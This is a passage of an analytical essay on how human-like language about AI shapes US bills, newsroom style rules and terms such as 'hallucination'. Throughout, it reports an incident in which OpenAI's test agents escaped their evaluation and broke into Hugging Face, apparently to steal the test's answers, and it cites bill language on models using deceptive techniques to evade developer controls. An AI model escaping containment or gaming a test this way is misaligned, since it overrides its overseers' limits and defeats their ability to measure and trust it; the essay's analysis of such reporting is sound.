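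The FRONTIER Act handles the same difficulty differently. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes conduct by a model that "would constitute murder, assault, extortion, or theft" if an individual committed it. All four crimes depend partly on the individual's state of mind, and the definition doesn't explain what a regulator should assume about that. But it does keep the developer's role explicit, because it defines the risk as one that a developer's own activities will contribute to the harm.

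### Whether large fears crowd out smaller ones

Lawmakers could write sound rules about AI that escapes human control and still neglect the other harms AI causes. Critics of the more dramatic warnings have long argued that talk of AI destroying humanity distracts people from the harm it already does.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society, or stressed its benefits, and then said how worried they were about different dangers. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which worried participants more than catastrophe did. In the University of Zurich's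 announcement, Gilardi said the public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

Hoes called the warnings "sci-fi doom" when she publicized the results. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objected to the phrase but pointed out that it makes the finding more credible, because a researcher who dismissed the warnings had no wish to defend them.

The large sample makes this good evidence about what people worry about after reading a few headlines. Legislatures are different because their time is limited. A person can worry about both superintelligence and chatbot fraud, but a committee that spends its last free week before an election on superintelligence can't spend it on fraud. The experiments also measured concern and did not ask people to divide a budget or rank bills.

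Burnham's announcement is a small counterexample to the worry that leaders who imagine uncontrollable machines will forget about ordinary software security. He warned of systems that could "build themselves without human control", which is very dramatic language for a government. In the same announcement he promised to pass a cybersecurity bill requiring essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and ordered a review of every department's defences. He had an immediate reason, since somebody had just attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, apparently with the help of AI tools.

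### Words, events and lobbying

Most of the ideas in these bills predate the summer's headlines. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) wrote that the act would treat AI systems as products and make developers liable for them. Around the same time, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory government testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The pressure to act grew in 2026. In September, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill.

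The FRONTIER Act allows a closer comparison because an earlier version exists. In June, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) described a draft that already required large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft didn't count a model's use of "deceptive techniques" to evade its developer's controls as a safety incident, although California and New York did. Within weeks, the drafters had added this strongly human term to the July bill and kept the three duties on companies. The attack may have prompted the addition, but the drafters could instead have copied it from the states.

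Lobbying and public opinion are also easier to trace than metaphors. Lieu's office cited an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down. The question was about exactly this measure, so the result shows that the idea was popular but not why. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the groups backing the bill, called the attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot". The Office of Rep. Whitesides said that a separate bill on self-improving AI was prompted by a July statement signed by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies.

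Past defeats influence drafters too. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state legislators had moved from liability toward transparency partly because of the controversy over SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The resulting laws lack liability rules mainly because sponsors had learned what they could get passed, though a critic who saw only the laws might blame talk of autonomous machines.

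Researchers could separate these causes better than anyone has so far. They could collect successive drafts of each bill, along with the memos lobbyists sent between drafts, and look for measures that were added or dropped when the language changed but the known facts did not. Or they could run an experiment in which legislators read one of two briefings on the same incident, one about an agent that went rogue and the other about a company that lost control of a test, and then rank the same list of measures.

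The number of legislators limits how small an effect such an experiment could detect. If all 535 members of Congress took part, it would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about d = 0.24. With all of the roughly 7,400 state legislators, it would have the same chance of detecting an effect of about d = 0.07, which is larger than the average effect of 0.04 for metaphorical words in political experiments. The experiment would still be worth running, because Amber Sinha's claim that metaphors "derail" policy implies an effect large enough for it to detect.

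## What newsrooms and standards bodies propose instead

The best-known rules for journalists come from the Associated Press (AP), a news agency whose stylebook many American newsrooms follow. AP added a chapter on AI in August 2023. Meir's *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook* says journalists should avoid attributing human characteristics to AI systems or using gendered pronouns for them, and should remember that the people who build them have biases and aims. AP Stylebook's *AI* guide explains that the systems can seem to think and feel but don't.

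Most of the chapter is about reporting, not vocabulary. AP wants stories to explain how a system works, how well it performs, who makes money from it and whom it may harm. It also warns against quoting a company's claims about the power of its own product without checking them. In the Reuters Institute's *Focus on the humans, not the robots* (2023), Garance Burke, the AP reporter who led the work, said that stories implying that models have feelings or human-like agency don't help the public understand them. But the rule is hard to keep, and in the same interview Burke herself spoke of the choices a child welfare model might make and of what a language model "knows".

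AP has since extended the chapter. Roush's *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (2026) reports that the edition published in May describes AI agents as systems designed to act autonomously for a person or institution, and advises writers to explain what the agent is used for. In August someone on Bluesky asked AP to ban "hallucinate", calling the word inaccurate and "industry-friendly". PetaPixel's *AP Stylebook Was Asked to Ban 'Hallucinate' When Referring to AI Mistakes* (2026) reports that AP didn't seem ready to change its position but might reconsider.

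On 23 September AP posted a blunter warning on X: "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand." Landymore (2026) collected the angry replies in *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown*. Alan Rozenshtein, by then on Anthropic's technical staff, doubted that a style book should make "such confident metaphysical pronouncements". Dean Ball of OpenAI said that AIs clearly think, and that a definition of thinking is flawed if it excludes something that can solve famous mathematical problems by itself. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued that people use such words all the time without meaning them literally, and cited an AP film review that had described the robot Optimus Prime as mourning and loving.

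Shevlin's example is weak, because everyone who reads a review of a Transformers film knows the robot is fictional. Rozenshtein's objection is better. AP could have told reporters to avoid "understands" because it is vague, which is true whether or not machines understand anything. AP instead based the rule on a claim about machine minds, which gave people who reject the claim a reason to ignore the rule. Forbidding "understand" while allowing "hallucinate" is also odd, unless AP thinks readers no longer take "hallucinate" literally.

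A month later, a reader asked Anika Collier Navaroli, who writes an advice column on technology, what journalists should do instead. In Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* (2026), she passed on AP's advice to explain what a system does, how well it performs, who built it and whom it could affect, and suggested consulting critics such as Eryk Salvaggio and Emily Bender. Navaroli compared the attack on Hugging Face to a young relative getting onto a hotel's Wi-Fi by remembering from an earlier holiday that the password was a surname and a room number. Nobody would say the child had escaped containment. The comparison makes the attack sound less dramatic, but it also attributes a child's "ton of motivation" to the agents, which is more than "rogue" does. Navaroli blames journalists for borrowing the companies' human terms, though OpenAI's first statement on the attack didn't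 contain the word "rogue".

### Other names for a hallucination

The US standards institute, NIST, uses "confabulation" instead of the usual "hallucination" or "fabrication". NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) defines it as "the production of confidently stated but erroneous or false content", and includes output that contradicts the user's input or the model's own earlier text. According to a footnote, NIST avoids the usual words because some commenters objected that both attribute human characteristics to the system, which NIST counts as a risk in itself.

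The same objection applies to "confabulation." In medicine, it describes patients, often with damaged memories, who fill the gaps with invented events and believe them. It fits a chatbot better than "hallucination" in one way, since it concerns statements rather than perceptions. AuntMinnie's *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate?* reports an exchange between doctors in which one described citing made-up references as an example of confabulation. But the word still implies a memory and a sincere belief, and NIST's use of "confidently" adds an attitude. The main advantage of "confabulation" may be that few newspaper readers know the word and so have no picture to misapply, though they also won't know what it means.

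"Fabrication" is easier to understand and makes clear that the content is made up. But people who call a statement a fabrication usually mean that it is a deliberate lie.

One proposal from philosophy is to call chatbot output "bullshit", Harry Frankfurt's term for statements made without regard for whether they are true. Frankfurt distinguished this from lying, because a liar cares about the truth enough to hide it. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a reply that questions whether Frankfurt's category fits a machine, describes how Hicks, Humphries and Slater applied it to chatbots in 2024. They distinguish "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from "hard" bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is up to. They are sure that ChatGPT produces the soft kind and think it may produce the hard kind.

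Calling ChatGPT's output "bullshit" in the soft sense doesn't imply that it has a mind, because something with no intentions can't intend to tell the truth. The hard sense does imply an intention, which Hicks and his colleagues defend using Dennett's intentional stance. A newspaper that printed the word would have trouble keeping the two senses separate, since in ordinary speech a bullshitter is a person with something to gain.

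The word "bullshit" also describes all of a chatbot's output, including the true statements, so a reporter would still need another word for the false ones. Hicks and his colleagues argued that "hallucination" had encouraged a mistaken remedy, connecting chatbots to real sources, which had not worked well. That remedy has since had some success, for example in reducing how often models invent software packages. Indifference to truth also doesn't fit a model that declines to answer about half the questions in a factual test, as one of OpenAI's did, since human bullshitters seldom admit that they don't know.

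Bender and Inie would replace "hallucination" with "undesirable output".

| Term | What it implies about the model | What readers still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | It perceives things | What kind of error it made |
| Confabulation | It has a faulty memory and believes the result | What kind of error it made |
| Fabrication | It may have meant to deceive | Whether anyone intended the falsehood |
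| Soft bullshit | Nothing, strictly, but the everyday word suggests a person | Whether the statement was false |
| Hard bullshit | It intends to mislead people about what it is doing | Whether the statement was false |
| Undesirable output | Nothing | Whether the output was false, rude or dangerous |
| False statement, invented citation | Very little | Why it happened |

The plain phrases in the last row seem best for most news stories. "ChatGPT produced six citations to cases that don't exist" is short, and readers can check it. None of the terms indicates whether an attacker was involved, so the reporter has to state that separately.

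### Substitutes for reporters and legislators

Bender and Inie's broader method is to notice the human wording, find an alternative, and make a habit of using it. The alternative should describe what people use the system for and make people the ones who act. Bender and Inie suggest "probabilistic automation" for "artificial intelligence", "conversation simulator" for "chatbot", "text input" for "prompt", and "success condition" for "goal". For "AI agent", they offer "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator" for now, partly because they like its ugly acronym. They invite better ideas.

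"Success condition" improves on "goal" in a story about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's test rewarded a right answer however the agent got it, so the condition OpenAI set differed from the result it wanted. "Goal" could mean either, and the Kill Switch Act's definition of a loss of control has the same weakness. "Software manipulator" is less helpful because it could describe a person, and "unverified" is a criticism that won't be true of every product.

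Some of Bender and Inie's substitutes break their own rule. Glessmer lists one that changes "the model consumes data" to "data is used in setting model weights". This removes the eating metaphor but still doesn't name the company that collected the data, as "OpenAI trained the model on the data" would. Bender and Inie also prefer to say what a chatbot is "good for" instead of what it is "good at", which Downes called a small difference.

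Bender and Inie admit that the new phrases can be clunky, but they expect them to sound normal if people keep using them. They are probably right, since this has happened to many technical terms. But repeated use could also make "hallucinate" lose its human meaning, and defenders of the word say it already has.

For statutes, Brookings recommends verbs that describe operations, such as "detect, classify, cluster, score, rank, and optimize". It would keep "decide" for when a person or institution takes an action with legal or material effects. Legislators should also name everyone involved. A law or guidance document could replace "AI verifies identity" with a statement of which contractor uses a face-matching program, who developed it, what data they trained it on and what threshold applies.

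This works well for programs that sort people or pictures, but less well for agents, which do other things. Of Brookings' six verbs, only "optimize" comes close to describing the attack on Hugging Face, and it is too general to distinguish an attack from harmless activity. Drafters could borrow from computer-crime laws, which already use "access" and "transmit". Reserving "decide" for people and institutions could also have a drawback. In the SCHUFA case, the applicant benefited because the court counted a credit agency's score as a decision.

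### One sentence, three ways

The attack on Hugging Face shows what a reporter gains and loses by following these rules. The three sentences below describe it first in the usual human terms, then in purely mechanical terms, and then in a form that names the company and describes the behaviour.

1. Rogue AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers.
2. During a software evaluation, language models produced commands that ran on outside servers and copied files.
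3. AI agents that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards used previously unknown software flaws to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, apparently in search of the test's answers.

The human version is the shortest, and "to steal the answers" is its most useful part, because a security team that knew the agents' target could have guarded it. An editor could delete "rogue" without losing a fact, since it adds only a hint of rebellion. The sentence leaves out OpenAI and all of its decisions.

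The mechanical version attributes no mind to anything, and every word of it is accurate. It leaves out both companies, but a reporter could add their names without describing the agents in human terms. It also leaves out the agents' adaptability, which is harder to restore. A reader would probably imagine a faulty script that sent commands to the wrong address. Such a script does the same thing every time, so blocking the address would stop it. Most of what OpenAI's agents tried against Hugging Face failed, and they kept trying other things. A manager who pictured a script might fix one vulnerability and consider the matter settled.

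A reporter can convey this persistence without words for mental states by giving the number of attempts or explaining that the model received the result of each command and then produced a different command. That takes another sentence, which won't fit in a headline.

The third version keeps the agents' purpose and their ability to find a way round obstacles, and it includes who ran the test and under what conditions. It is nearly twice as long as the first, although "OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face" would fit in a headline. It still uses human terms, because "in search of" attributes a goal to the agents. Like "Crime is a problem", it isn't neutral. "With reduced safeguards" makes OpenAI sound careless, and the sentence omits that the company reduced them to measure the most its models could do. It also omits the warnings that staff saw in May and June, which would make OpenAI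 look worse.

### Whether such rules work

The best evidence that an AP rule can change the news, and readers' minds, concerns immigration. In April 2013 AP stopped using the term "illegal immigrant". Djourelova (2023), in *Persuasion through Slanted Language*, compared places where the local press relied heavily on AP's copy with places where it didn't. The term almost vanished from AP's own reports. An earlier version of the study, *Media persuasion through slanted language* (2020), estimated that the number of articles using the term fell by 28% in outlets that relied on AP, relative to others.

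Opinions changed much less. *The power of word choice* (American Economic Association, 2023) reports that where newspapers relied on AP more by one standard deviation, support for increasing border security was 0.8 percentage points lower after the ban, or about 2% of the gap between Republicans and Democrats. The change was concentrated among moderates who had little contact with immigrants, and views on health care and gay marriage didn't change. Other newsrooms, including the Los Angeles Times, also dropped the term in the year of the ban (Pew Research Center, 2013). But Djourelova found no such effect when she measured reliance on Reuters instead, so a general change in the press is an unlikely explanation.

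This is better evidence about the news than most framing experiments provide, because people saw the new wording repeatedly in the papers they already read. The effect is still about as small as we would expect from those experiments. It may not be due to wording alone, because AP's reporters mostly complied by leaving out direct references to people's legal status, which also gave readers less information. A ban on human terms for AI could have the same side effect if reporters responded by writing sentences like the mechanical one above.

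AP's rule on AI is also harder to enforce. An editor can search a story for "illegal immigrant", but has to judge whether "the agent tried" attributes a human characteristic. By October 2026, three years after AP issued the guidance and a month after the warning, Navaroli had lost count of the stories about agents "going rogue". The phrase kept appearing in headlines in November. Many of the outlets that used it don't have to follow AP.

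News articles seldom pair AI with verbs such as "knows", but this doesn't show that reporters follow the rule, because nobody has published a comparison of the years before and after August 2023. The database behind the finding would allow such a comparison, since it includes some of the earliest articles about AI as well as recent ones, according to News From The States.

It is even less certain whether the substitutes help readers. Inie and colleagues came closest to testing Bender and Inie's method when they asked people to choose between pairs of invented products, one described in human terms and the other in plain ones. The wording had no overall effect. But in the first of the two main studies, when people were asked which product they would trust for their own use, they chose the one described as thinking, knowing or deciding in 363 of 642 choices, or 57%. AP's September warning covers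 this kind of word, so AP may have singled out the words that matter most. However, the preference may have come from the products themselves, since each kind of wording was tied to particular products. It may also be due to chance, since testing several kinds of wording can occasionally produce a difference where there is no real effect.

Trusting a shopping app is also very different from understanding a cyberattack. Hou and colleagues' reading test is more relevant, although they used it only to exclude careless readers. They published their data, so somebody could check whether readers of the plain versions scored higher.
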